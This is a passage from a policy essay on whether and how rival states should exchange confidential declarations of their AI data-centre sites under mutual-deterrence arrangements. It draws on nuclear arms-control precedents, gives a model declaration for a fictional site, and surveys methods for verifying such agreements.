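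The case for disclosing the building list is weaker than the case for disclosing the addresses. If satellite images already let an attacker identify the right buildings well enough to disable more than 85 per cent of a site's capacity, the list adds fewer than 5 percentage points and isn't worth the risk. Nor is it worth the risk if each state minds theft more than four times as much as assumed (*c* above 8). The addresses are worth disclosing until *c* passes 23.

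The decision about what to disclose depends most on *b*, which measures how much a state minds its own exposure. When *b* rises from 0.6 to above 0.9, the building list is no longer worth exchanging, and above about 0.97 the addresses aren't either. Negotiations could therefore fail because one government has decided that it will win the race, even if negotiators have spent months working out the exact risk of theft from a floor plan.

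Now suppose Aldria is an open society, so Belmar already knows ten of its sites, while Aldria knows only four of Belmar's. An equal exchange of addresses exposes another 12 per cent of Aldria's capacity and another 47 per cent of Belmar's. By the same formula, the exchange is worth about +39 to Aldria and −17 to Belmar, so Belmar should refuse. If Aldria also hands over its building list without asking for Belmar's, the exchange is worth about +25 to Aldria and +3 to Belmar, so both have reason to accept.

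This calculation leaves out the risks from other states and terrorists, and the chance that someone uses the information to start a war. Much of the disagreement about whether to disclose anything comes from these risks.

### Disclose nothing and secure the sites

The best arguments for secrecy come from critics who reject keeping AI projects vulnerable. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) wrote an early critique of MAIM for RAND, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr later restated its main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A state that reached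 superintelligence first could then block the attack. Each side would also watch the other with near paranoia, in what the three called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Mazarr also thinks MAIM is based on the wrong lesson from the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after any attack, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM instead relies on the first strike. Mazarr wants the United States to conceal, disperse, harden and back up its AI infrastructure, and wants both governments to formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Giving rivals a list of sites would defeat that concealment. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making AI infrastructure more resilient.

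The argument about hundreds of targets is strong against a plan to destroy a country's whole AI industry, but weaker against a plan to stop one very large training project, which may depend on a handful of clusters. The argument about thresholds is harder to answer. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a threat can work without an exact trigger. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas a data centre where AI systems have begun to design their successors may look the same as it did the week before, even to a rival that knows its address.

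Mazarr's proposal calls for the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI programmes while concealing parts of its own. If China followed the same advice, the United States would lose much of its view of those programmes. Mazarr can accept some ignorance because he expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that no single surprise would be decisive. If AI systems could produce a decisive lead within months, it would be very dangerous for both countries to hide and harden their sites, since each government would have to guess what the other had. The choice between secrecy and disclosure therefore depends heavily on how fast one expects AI to advance.

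### How theft weakens the threat

Securing the sites against theft also gives a rival more reason to attack them. Delaney thought China was unlikely to lose its power if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's, so a rival that can keep up by stealing weights loses little by not attacking.

Let *L* be the loss a rival expects if the leader gets far ahead, *r* the share of that loss it can avoid through theft, *q* the chance that an attack would prevent the rest, and *C* the cost of attacking, including the risk of a wider war. An attack is worthwhile if

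*q* × (1 − *r*) × *L* > *C*.

For example, *L* might be 100, *q* 0.6 and *C* 40. Without theft, attacking prevents an expected loss of 60 at a cost of 40, so the threat is believable. If theft would avoid half the loss, attacking prevents only 30, and the rival is better off not attacking. Attacking stops being worthwhile once theft can avoid more than a third of the loss.

MIRI describes a deterrent threat as a credible commitment to impose a penalty. Theft makes a threat of sabotage less credible, so the leader has less to fear from racing ahead. But theft also makes racing less attractive, because the leader will soon lose its advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) noted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

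This reassurance is weaker when *r* is small. That happens if the thief has far fewer chips, and so cannot run as many copies of the model, or if AI systems are improving themselves so quickly that stolen weights may be out of date within weeks.

A company that makes its weights hard to steal may therefore give a rival a new reason to attack. With the numbers above, if better security cuts *r* from 0.5 to 0.1, the loss that an attack would prevent rises from 30 to 54, well above the cost of attacking. The rival may also expect to lose track of the project and decide to strike while it still can. A declaration can reduce that urgency, because a rival that will still know where the sites are next year can wait. So a host planning a major improvement in security should consider offering a declaration at the same time.

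### Rely on satellites and spies

Rivals could also disclose nothing and rely on what each can find out on its own. This has worked before. Talks on a nuclear freeze failed in 1964, but the similar Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded some years later. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to the arrival of satellites that could count missiles without the other side's help. Satellites can see large AI sites too. Governments would not have to negotiate a treaty or write a document that could leak, and they would trust their own satellite images more than a rival's list. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that the minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, and that deterrence can begin with what each state can do alone.

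Satellites cannot show how far a project has come, so governments would also rely on spies. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), objected that there is "a fine line" between spying to monitor a rival's progress and stealing its secrets to reach superintelligence first. An engineer who finds a foreign intruder in the company's network cannot tell whether the intruder wants to read the training logs or copy the model, and the intruder may well do both. The company has to treat every intrusion as theft and block it, which also ends the monitoring. Arnold noted that the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly allowed each other some spying, but that failed missions still nearly caused dangerous escalation.

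Spies and satellites can also mislead. In one of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud service. In another, American spy agencies fail to notice a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first.

A declaration answers part of Arnold's objection, because a rival that already has the addresses need not break into a network to find them. But much of what Arnold wants states to watch, such as new algorithms and more efficient ways of learning from data, would not appear on a list of data centres. Rivals would still spy to learn about those, and hosts would still treat the spies as thieves.

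This approach also relies on conditions that may not last. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, observed that nobody is trying very hard to hide AI projects now, and that keeping it that way will take deliberate effort. Barnett and Scher raised a similar doubt about sabotage, since each side may run out of methods as the other repairs its defences. Relying on satellites and spies is reasonable while sites are large and exposed, but states that do so will have no warning of when it will stop working.

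### Declare the sites to the rival alone

A private declaration gives the rival the information it needs while keeping it from terrorists and burglars. It also makes the discovery of an unlisted site easier to interpret. Without an agreement, a newly found data centre might be a secret project or one that analysts had overlooked. If both governments have promised to list every large site, an unlisted one is a breach, and the rival can demand an explanation before anyone considers force. Mowshowitz warned that the rewards for secrecy and for breaking such deals would be "immense", so a government should not take the other's list on trust.

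The most serious worry is that a complete list encourages a surprise attack. In the twelve-site example, Aldria could destroy 41 per cent of Belmar's capacity before the two exchanged addresses and lists of buildings, and 90 per cent afterwards. If Belmar did nothing in response, an attack would leave Aldria with 1.7 times Belmar's AI capacity before the exchange and ten times afterwards. Belmar could do the same calculation and decide to attack first. Arnold described this kind of spiral, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to.

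A list of missile silos could help an attacker disarm its victim, but destroying data centres leaves the victim's missiles able to retaliate. If Aldria attacks Belmar's data centres and Belmar responds in kind with the list it received, both states are left with 10 per cent of their capacity and Aldria gains no lead. If only Aldria has a list, Belmar can destroy just 41 per cent of Aldria's capacity in return, and Aldria ends up with almost six times as much as Belmar. A one-sided list is therefore much more dangerous than a mutual one, so the two governments should hand over their lists at the same moment. In the lopsided exchange described earlier, Aldria's building list would leave it somewhat more exposed than Belmar, a disadvantage that this simple calculation does not include.

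This reply assumes that the victim is able and willing to retaliate. It would fail if the attacker's AI had already made its missile defences reliable, or if the victim's leaders feared that retaliation would end in nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues warned that fear of a first strike can make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear is unjustified. They were discussing attacks on nuclear forces, but leaders who see ninety per cent of their AI capacity on a rival's target list might feel similar pressure. Rendall and colleagues also found it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, unless the rival's AI was evidently improving itself very quickly.

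The worry is weakest for sites the rival has already found. In the example, the five unknown sites account for about three-quarters of the 49 points that the two lists add. The increase would be smaller for a country whose large sites are mostly on public maps. A list can also prevent some attacks, because a government has less reason to fear a new building when it understands what the building is. It isn't clear which effect is larger. The danger would grow in a crisis, so governments would do better to exchange lists during a calm period than to demand them when each already suspects the other of a breakout.

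### Publish everything

Publishing the declaration would let far more people check it. Journalists, local residents and private satellite analysts could point out a missing site. Other governments, which have their own reasons to fear a dangerous AI project, would not have to rely on what Washington or Beijing chose to tell them. A leak could not cause a diplomatic crisis, because the declaration would already be public. Owners of large sites would often give up very little, since the addresses are already known.

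If "everything" includes interior plans and staff names, the proposal fails the same test as before. These details are not worth giving to one rival, and publishing them only adds more possible thieves. It would be more defensible to publish only the addresses and the list of AI buildings.

The benefits of publication have to come from better checking and from reassuring other states. Publication does not increase what the rival can threaten, because the rival would have the information anyway. In the example, if publishing the addresses doubled their theft risk to 1 point, their ratio would fall from 58 to 29, still far above the line. If publishing the building list raised its theft risk from 1 point to more than 4, the list would not be worth publishing. Based on these numbers, which are also assumed, it seems better to publish the addresses and give the building list only to the rival.

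Smaller sites that nobody has found yet are an exception. A capable state may eventually find them, but a terrorist group probably could not, and the example accounts only for theft, not for attacks by such groups. A government cannot take back an address it has published, but it can give these addresses to the rival now and publish them later if the sites become widely known.

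## Writing the declaration and keeping it confidential

Two governments that agree to exchange the locations of their AI sites must decide which sites to list, how exact the list must be and who may read it. Arms control treaties dealt with the same questions for missiles and nuclear materials, and a drafter can borrow much of their wording. But the borrowed clauses need changes, because those treaties mostly cover things that governments own or closely license and that stay in place for years. Private companies own most AI sites and can fill an empty building with chips in a few months.

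### Which sites count

Drafters can set the minimum size for a listed site in power or in chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks on civilian nuclear programmes, has a similar problem with uranium, because a tonne of one kind may be far more dangerous than a tonne of another. Its standard safeguards agreement, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, counts uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more in "effective kilograms":

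effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment²

A hundred kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 per cent counts as a quarter of an effective kilogram, and the same weight enriched to 90 per cent counts as 81. Any place that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram is a "facility". H100-equivalents are a similar measure for chips, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by how well each performs.

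A limit on power is easier to check from outside, because power can be estimated from a site's cooling equipment. But it treats countries unequally, since ten megawatts runs more than twice as many H100-equivalents with Abilene's chips as with Horinger's. It also loosens over time. If performance per watt doubled every two years, a site just under the limit could hold four times as much compute after four years. A limit in H100-equivalents treats both countries alike, but nobody can count chips from a satellite, and as chips improve, the limit would eventually cover ordinary company server rooms.

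A drafter can avoid the worst problems of both limits by listing any site that exceeds either one and letting experts revise the numbers. The Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access than the older safeguards agreements, similarly lets the agency's board amend the Protocol's technical lists on the advice of a group of experts. The change takes effect four months later without a new treaty.

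The Protocol also has a useful rule against splitting material among small locations. A state reports each location that holds more than ten tonnes of unprocessed uranium. For locations with between one and ten tonnes, it reports only a national total, and only if that total exceeds ten tonnes. An AI agreement could require an address for every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents and a single national total for sites between 1,000 and 10,000. A government that split a cluster of 100,000 among 20 small sites would not have to give their addresses, but its national total would rise by 100,000. Without such a rule, other states would probably discover that a limit was badly chosen only after new data centres had been built just below it.

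Operators could also split a site on paper, since one company may own the land, another the chips and a utility the substation. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) advise states to ignore ownership when deciding which buildings belong to a site, and to explain any boundary that appears drawn to exclude a building. In the guidelines' worked example, the fictional state of Ruritania has moved a boundary to exclude three former uranium research buildings, and attaches a note explaining that private companies bought them and are willing to talk to the IAEA.

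The Additional Protocol is a poor model for private companies' duties. A state must report relevant nuclear research anywhere in the world if it funds, authorises or controls the work. For private research, it need only make "every reasonable effort" to report the most sensitive kinds. Nearly all AI work would fall under this weaker duty. The stronger duty would suit chips that companies rent abroad because it applies worldwide, but governments would need laws to make companies report, which can take a long time. The United States signed its Additional Protocol in June 1998, passed the implementing law in December 2006 and sent its first declaration in July 2009, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009).

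The text should also state explicitly that the list is complete. Under their 1988 agreement, India and Pakistan tell each other where their nuclear sites are and promise not to attack them. In January 1992, days after they first exchanged lists, a news agency quoted unnamed Pakistani officials complaining that India had left out important sites. Mehmood (2024) argues in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* that an omission would not break the agreement, because its wording does not require a list of all sites. The agreement refers to each country's "nuclear installations and facilities", which many readers would take to mean all of them. This ambiguity has suited both governments, but it would be dangerous between AI rivals because neither could treat an unlisted site as a breach.

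### Facts about each site

Under the Additional Protocol, a state describes every building on a nuclear site, including its use and, if the use does not make them obvious, its contents, and attaches a map. Under the IAEA guidelines, the description should include the number of floors and approximate floor area, and the map should show the exact boundary, roads, railways, rivers, scale and north. The example declaration for Ruritania, a fictional state, lists buildings ranging from a pilot uranium enrichment plant to a cafeteria of 1,100 square metres. For the guards' building, it gives only the size and purpose, with a warning that managed access will apply there.

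The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required similar drawings of missile bases. A memorandum on the website of the Federation of American Scientists specifies scale drawings with boundaries, road and rail entrances, and reference points with coordinates. These drawings leave out building interiors, so a drafter can use almost the same format for data centres. The drawing should include ordinary buildings such as the canteen, because a rival that can identify them has no reason to suspect or attack them.

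Data centres, unlike missile bases, have tenants. Ruritania's example again offers a format for declaring them. Its first declaration reports that an outside agency leases about a third of one building, and its next update reports that the share has grown to half. An AI declaration could give each large developer a code letter and use the same letter at every site. If "Project C" occupied one hall at Site 3 and two at Site 7, the rival could add up the project's computing power and see which buildings to leave alone, without learning which company was behind it. Outside researchers can often guess the company, so the code would only delay a spy. The host could promise to name the company if the rival raised a formal concern about it.

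Companies will object less to declaring a site's capacity than to declaring how much of it they use. American nuclear officials told GAO that a fuel plant's actual yearly production was commercially sensitive, while the amount its licence allowed was already public. An AI declaration can likewise give the maximum power of each hall and leave out daily consumption.

Rounding the number of chips also protects companies, but it creates room for cheating. If a host rounds each of 12 sites to the nearest 10,000 H100-equivalents, it can understate each by almost 5,000 and leave out nearly 60,000 in all without declaring a false figure. The IAEA's accounting rules avoid this by adding up the weights in a batch of material before rounding. A host could do the same with its chips, rounding each site's count to the nearest 10,000 but adding up the exact counts and rounding the national total to the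 nearest 1,000.

If the declaration includes too few facts, the recipient will send many questions or spy more. The Additional Protocol lets the IAEA request clarification of any entry, and an AI agreement needs a similar right with a deadline for the reply. A declaration with too many facts will be filed late, because companies' lawyers will argue over each entry.

### Keeping the outside visible

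A declaration can be short if satellites can confirm most of it and the host doesn't start hiding things. In the SALT I agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to hide what they had agreed to limit. Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in the copy held by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, bars each side from interfering with the other's national technical means, such as satellites, and from using "deliberate concealment measures" that impede them. The Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, signed the same day, has the same ban.

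Both texts also allow each side to keep its current construction practices. The exception made sense for shipyards that had always worked under a roof. But construction practices for data centres change with each generation of chips, and they already differ between the two countries. Chinese builders often put substations indoors, and standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans. The 1972 wording would allow both practices to continue, although each makes a site harder to recognise.

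"Deliberate" is also hard to apply to a private company. An operator might put screens around its cooling towers because neighbours complained about the noise, and the screens would hide the fans as effectively as camouflage. An AI agreement would work better with a list of features that must stay visible from above, such as cooling equipment, backup generators and outgoing power lines, because inspectors would not have to prove intent. An operator with a good reason to cover a listed feature could do so if its government told the rival beforehand and gave the figure that the cover would hide. If many operators suddenly started putting roofs over their cooling yards, that would suggest the list was too short.

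### How exact the coordinates should be

India and Pakistan give each other latitudes and longitudes, but apparently not exact ones. In the 1999 lists, the only ones available to the public, Mehmood found coordinates in degrees and minutes, without seconds. He says the point may mark only the middle of a wider protected area, and concludes that the real site lies within a circle three to six kilometres in radius, which covers up to 113 square kilometres. He also writes that for some sensitive sites the two countries give the position of a nearby town.

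This vagueness helps answer critics who fear that the lists would help an attacker. It suits an agreement meant to keep weapons away, because a commander can avoid a whole circle, but a vulnerability agreement has the opposite purpose. Blurring would also protect the wrong sites, because a rival most needs a list to find the smaller buildings. An analyst with a satellite photograph can find a gigawatt campus in 113 square kilometres in minutes, but a 10-megawatt building in an industrial district may have a hundred lookalikes.

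A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometres and a second about 31 metres. Rounding both coordinates to the nearest minute can put the stated point 1.3 kilometres from the true one, while rounding to the nearest second keeps it within about 22 metres. One reference point given to the nearest second, together with a scale drawing, therefore locates every building on a campus. This precision also lets an attacker avoid hitting neighbouring buildings. Coordinates that lead to a company's head office instead of its data centre would be an early sign that officials had copied a business register without checking it.

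Even exact coordinates don't prevent every accident. The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026) reported General Anil Chauhan's account of the fighting in May 2025. Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, said that an Indian munition looking for radars near Sargodha may have failed to find one and hit the Kirana Hills nuclear facility by mistake. The lists are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Pakistan had declared the site. A weapon that searches for its own target may hit a declared site unless someone has programmed it to avoid it.

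### Who receives the list

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had an extensive database of the numbers, types and locations of the weapons it covered (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2020). The two governments gave each other coordinates and site diagrams but withheld these from the public. Under the older START treaty, a government could eventually publish much of what the other had reported to it, unless the other objected, but it could never publish coordinates or people's names or passport numbers.

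A total ban on publishing coordinates would make little sense for American data centres, because local permit offices publish their addresses anyway. The recipient should have to keep the declaration secret, but the host should remain free to publish facts about its own sites.

Governments could instead give the list to an international body. Article 15 of the Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to protect commercial and industrial secrets through rules on handling documents, conditions of employment for staff and procedures for suspected breaches. The IAEA's board approves and periodically reviews these rules. A similar body could reassure countries outside the exchange by confirming that a declaration exists and meets the agreed format. But if the body kept the coordinates to itself, the rival could not threaten the sites, so a vulnerability agreement also needs the governments to exchange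 coordinates directly.

Data centres, unlike missile bases, have commercial competitors. A government that learns how fast a foreign company is expanding might tell its own AI companies. The agreement should therefore forbid the recipient to share the list with companies, allies or the press, and should name the offices that may hold copies. The host can't check compliance directly, but it can watch for signs of a breach, such as the declaration's code letters or rounded figures appearing in a newspaper or a competitor's investment plan.

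India and Pakistan provide a good model for the handover. On 1 January 2026, Pakistani officials gave their list of nuclear installations and facilities to an Indian diplomat in Islamabad while Indian officials gave theirs to a Pakistani diplomat in New Delhi (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities*, 2026). Neither side had to go first. Both governments announced the exchange but kept the lists secret.

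India and Pakistan's 2026 exchange of lists of nuclear installations was their 35th in a row, and it came less than eight months after the two countries had fought (News On AIR, *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement*, 2026). Akhtar and Neog (2024), in *Through the Sands of Time*, credit the agreement's long life to its narrow scope and modest goals. New START's data exchange was part of a wider deal on limits and inspections, and it stopped when that deal broke down. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the United States then stopped sending its own data, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia said in 2023 that it would still give notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Two cases are thin evidence, but they favour putting the exchange of AI sites in its own agreement, so that it could survive a dispute over inspections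 or chip exports.

### The American list that leaked in 2009

On 7 May 2009 the US Government Printing Office put a 266-page draft of the country's first Additional Protocol declaration on its public website. The draft described hundreds of civilian nuclear sites and activities, including work at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Oak Ridge laboratories. One of its 14 diagrams showed part of a building at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee where the government stores highly enriched uranium, and the text gave the building and vault numbers. Another showed a plutonium storage area at the Savannah River site in South Carolina, and 11 showed civilian nuclear facilities.

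GAO traced the mistake through almost every office that had handled the document. The Energy Department had marked each page of its contribution "Official Use Only", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had delivered its part by hand on a disc. The Commerce Department then merged the contributions with software from the IAEA, which printed "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive" on the pages. That is the IAEA's highest classification, but it has no legal force in the United States. The software could not add an American marking, so Commerce officials would have had to print, stamp and rescan every page, and they did not do this.

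The State Department called the draft "Sensitive but Unclassified", a label that Congress's clerks rarely saw. The National Security Council passed the draft to the White House clerks without clear instructions. In the House of Representatives, the Parliamentarian read the one-page covering message but not the draft, saw the word "unclassified" and ordered it printed. A clerk who found the markings confusing locked the document in a safe and consulted four offices. One was the IAEA in New York, where an official correctly told her that each country may decide whether to publish its own declaration. By her account, colleagues in the House and the White House told her that the document was unclassified, and she sent it to the printers. The printers scanned it overnight without reading it.

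The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that campaigns against excessive government secrecy, found the file on 1 June and posted a copy. The Printing Office took its own copy down the next day, according to its inspector general's report (Ogden, 2009, *Publication of House Document 111-37 on U.S. Nuclear Sites*). By then the office had printed more than 900 copies and shipped about 240. The text was still on several websites in October, and by December the office had locked up around 670 of the printed copies.

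Opinions about the danger differed. The Washington Times (2009) quoted Senator Christopher Bond, the senior Republican on the intelligence committee, who called the document "a virtual treasure map". Energy Secretary Steven Chu told a House hearing that he was concerned about the uranium store at Y-12. Steven Aftergood of the Federation replied that the locations were not secret, so listing them added no risk, according to eWeek's *U.S. Nuclear Information Leaked on GPO Web site*.

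Officials from the Energy and Commerce departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told GAO that the leak did not appear to have damaged national security. The laboratories and power plants reviewed their defences, and the Energy Department did not increase security at any of its sites. But no agency formally assessed the damage, and the officials' own agencies had helped prepare the document. The officials still considered the compiled list sensitive, even though most of its contents were public. The Federation of American Scientists found it odd that GAO accepted this view and recommended stricter secrecy when no harm had followed. Both positions are defensible, since a compiled list saves a thief work even if it contains no secrets.

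The best explanation for the lack of visible harm is that officials had removed the dangerous facts before anyone made a mistake. Congress had forbidden the declaration from including classified information or anything of direct national security significance about defence or Energy Department sites. The Energy Department alone had reviewed its entries at three levels. An AI declaration needs the same test, and should include only entries that the host could bear to see on the internet.

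GAO recommended that the agencies agree on how to mark and handle future declarations, and that the State Department make clear in the President's message whether Congress may print them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2010) told a Senate committee that it agreed. These are good rules for an AI declaration too, because the 2009 leak happened before the document left the United States, so no promise by the recipient could have prevented it. More people would handle an AI declaration, including landlords, chip owners and electricity companies. Each page should carry a marking valid under the host's law and a plain instruction not to publish it.

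### How often to update it

India and Pakistan exchange full lists each January. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) also requires them to report changes as they occur. Under the Additional Protocol, a state sends its first declaration within 180 days and then, by 15 May each year, an update for the previous calendar year. If a new building opens on 1 January 2026, the state may wait until 15 May 2027 to report it, more than 16 months later. That delay is tolerable for a reactor that takes years to build, but xAI reportedly set up its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, so a company could build a similar site and run it for a year before it appeared on a list.

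Suppose a country's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and nobody reports changes between lists. A list that is *t* years old then covers at most 1/2.5^*t* of current capacity. That is 63 per cent after six months, 40 per cent after a year and 29 per cent after 16 months. Longer intervals mean less work for companies and fewer documents that could leak, but if the interval is too long, satellites will keep finding sites that the host says it was about to declare. A reasonable compromise seems to be a full list every six months, as under New START, with notices of large changes in between.

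Updates also need a rule for entries they do not mention. Under the IAEA guidelines, a state should write "No Change" when nothing has changed, and resubmit any altered entry in full with a reference to the old one. But an entry that the update does not mention still counts as valid. For data centres, it would be safer for states to confirm every entry in every update, so that an accidental omission could not be read as a declaration that a hall had stayed the same.

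### Notice of new sites and moved chips

Between full lists, the main question is whether the host reports changes before or after they happen. The U.S. Department of State's *Notification Protocol* for the START treaty gave each side five days after most changes to report what had changed, where and when. Nuclear safeguards use advance notice for exports. A state normally tells the IAEA at least two weeks before it prepares more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material for shipping abroad. The same rule applies to smaller shipments to the same country if they total more than that amount within three months.

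Advance notice suits large movements of chips, because chips are hard to trace once they leave a building. A host might give two weeks' notice of any transfer of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, and of smaller transfers that together exceed that number within three months. The notice would name the sending and receiving sites but leave out the route and the day, since those details would help a hijacker. For routine replacements, a report up to five days afterwards would be enough.

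Each national total should equal the previous total plus additions and minus removals. If a host declared a million H100-equivalents in January, added 300,000 and scrapped 50,000, its July list should show 1.25 million. If it shows 1.21 million, the host must explain the missing 40,000, which could fill four sites at the reporting limit. The IAEA calls such a gap in nuclear accounts "material unaccounted for".

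For a new site, the host could give notice when a company applies for power, when builders break ground or when the first chips arrive. Companies abandon many projects at the planning stage, so giving notice at the power application would list many data centres that are never built, and would reveal business plans. Waiting for the chips would leave the rival almost no time to react. Breaking ground is the best trigger for ordinary construction, because satellites can see it too. That trigger doesn't work when a company moves into an old factory, as xAI did for Colossus, so the agreement should add a second one, such as 60 days before the chips first run. For a project as fast as Colossus, the notice would still come about halfway through the work.

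A developer can transfer a training run to another large cluster over a network without moving any chips, which would make the code letters on the list wrong. Missile treaties are no help with this problem. Reporting every such move would be impractical and would reveal the current model's location to a thief. The host could instead report only when a project's share of a hall has changed by more than a quarter for over 30 days. The rival would have to accept that the list of buildings is more reliable than the list of their users.

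### A model declaration

The declaration below covers a site in Aldria, one of the two imaginary states in the earlier example. The site's coordinates are in the middle of the Atlantic.

**Aldria to Belmar. Site 3, Tarn Valley. Correct on 30 June. Confidential under Aldrian law: do not publish, print or forward Part B.**

| Part A: Aldria also publishes this | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reference point | 47°12′08″ N, 31°40′22″ W, north-east corner of the fence | Anyone can already find the site |
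| Critical civilian services | None | Warns all states what an attack would harm |

| Part B: for Belmar only | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Site diagram | Fence, roofs, outdoor cooling, substation, road entrances, scale and north | Matches what satellites see |
| Buildings 1 and 2 | AI halls, two floors, 30,000 m² and up to 120 MW each | Shows where the AI capacity is |
| Building 3 | Ordinary cloud servers, up to 15 MW | Belmar can leave it alone |
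| Buildings 4 to 6 | Offices, canteen, stores | Removes suspicion |
| AI chips | 250,000 H100-equivalents, to the nearest 10,000 | Shows the site's importance |
| Users | Project C: all of Building 1, half of Building 2. Cloud customers: the rest | Lets Belmar add up one project's capacity |
| People | About 320 by day and 40 at night; shifts change at 07:00 and 19:00 | Helps limit deaths |
| Emergency | 25 minutes to evacuate; duty line open at all hours, with agreed codes | Makes a warning usable |
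| Planned changes | Building 7 under construction, with about 900 builders; first chips to run from 1 November | Prevents surprise |

| Withheld | Reason |
|---|---|
| Name of Project C's developer | Would direct spies to one company; Aldria will give it if Belmar raises a formal concern |
| Interior plans, cable routes and alarms | Help a burglar far more than a missile crew |
| Location of model weights | One copy is enough for a thief, and destroying one achieves little |
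| Names, job titles and contractors | Would show recruiters whom to approach |
| Number of guards | Would help someone plan a break-in |
| Network and control systems | Would help hackers, and would soon be out of date |
| Power use over time | Would reveal commercial activity |

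## Checking that a declaration is true and complete

A government that receives a declaration must check that each listed site matches its description and that no sites are missing from the list. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues similarly divided the checking of AI rules into checks on declared and undeclared uses of chips. They noted that a state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check. Even perfect inspections of declared sites therefore achieve little if nobody looks for undeclared ones.

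Checking for undeclared sites is harder than confirming declared ones, because a host can prove that a data centre exists by letting a visitor in but has no comparable way to prove that there isn't another. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors usually deal with this. They start from the declared sites, where the claims are concrete, and search separately for omissions and contradictions. They also try to account for something that exists in limited quantity, such as AI chips, because a chip at a declared site cannot also be at a secret one.

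### How far the research has got

Researchers have mostly worked on how a state could prove that it trained and used its models within agreed rules, without revealing the models. This is a harder problem than checking a list of sites.

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, first published in November 2024, concluded that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if governments allowed it, but that most of the more technical methods needed years of development. In 2025 Baker and colleagues drew on interviews with 18 experts to set out six largely independent ways of checking, three based on hardware and three on people. They expected that a determined state could get round the hardware methods until research improved them, whereas interviews and whistleblower schemes needed little preparation. Harack and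 colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can split training among small data centres with little loss. They still thought that rules on data-centre computing, which were not verifiable at the time, could become verifiable with five years of serious effort.

The model declaration for Tarn Valley requires less information. It covers buildings, chips, people and users, and only the entry for users depends on what the computers are doing. Harack and colleagues wrote that a host already has ample means to show what equipment a building contains. Inspectors could therefore check most of the declaration with methods used in arms control for decades.

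Some of the research would work against a vulnerability agreement, under which a rival has to be able to disable a site and so needs to know where it is. Armed forces don't want rivals to know where all their chips are, so Harack and colleagues suggested hardware that a rival can monitor but not accurately locate, and data centres in containers that the owner could move to undisclosed places. These ideas might suit a treaty that limits how states use AI.

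More recent work is optimistic about secrecy. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argued that new tools could make AI agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a blog post, holds that the two countries could both slow automated AI development without naively trusting each other. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, went through the nuclear agency's methods one by one for use on AI. The methods differ a great deal in readiness and in what they give away:

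| Method | What it can confirm | What a spy could learn | Access needed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling, construction | Nothing new | None | In use |
| Power and heat readings | Whether activity fits the declared capacity | Business activity; secrets if readings are very frequent | A meter on site | Meters exist; tamper-proof versions need work |
| Sealed cameras | Whether chips enter or leave | Faces, deliveries, routines | Cameras at doors or racks | In use at nuclear sites |
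| Visits under managed access | Number and type of chips, use of rooms | Part of the layout, some staff | Escorted entry | In use in arms control |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Almost any false or missing entry | Who works there | Private contact with staff | Could start soon |
| Chip records | The national total | Suppliers and customers | Factory and customs records | Partial |
| Chips that report their location | The rough region of each chip | The same | A secret key in each chip and a network link | Possible; not yet secure against a state |
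| Network taps and sensors on chips | Whether declared work is the real work | Potentially the work itself | Devices throughout the site | Research |
| AI inspector | One agreed yes-or-no question | Very little, if it works as intended | Code and data inside a protected computer | Research and small pilots |

### Confirming a declared site

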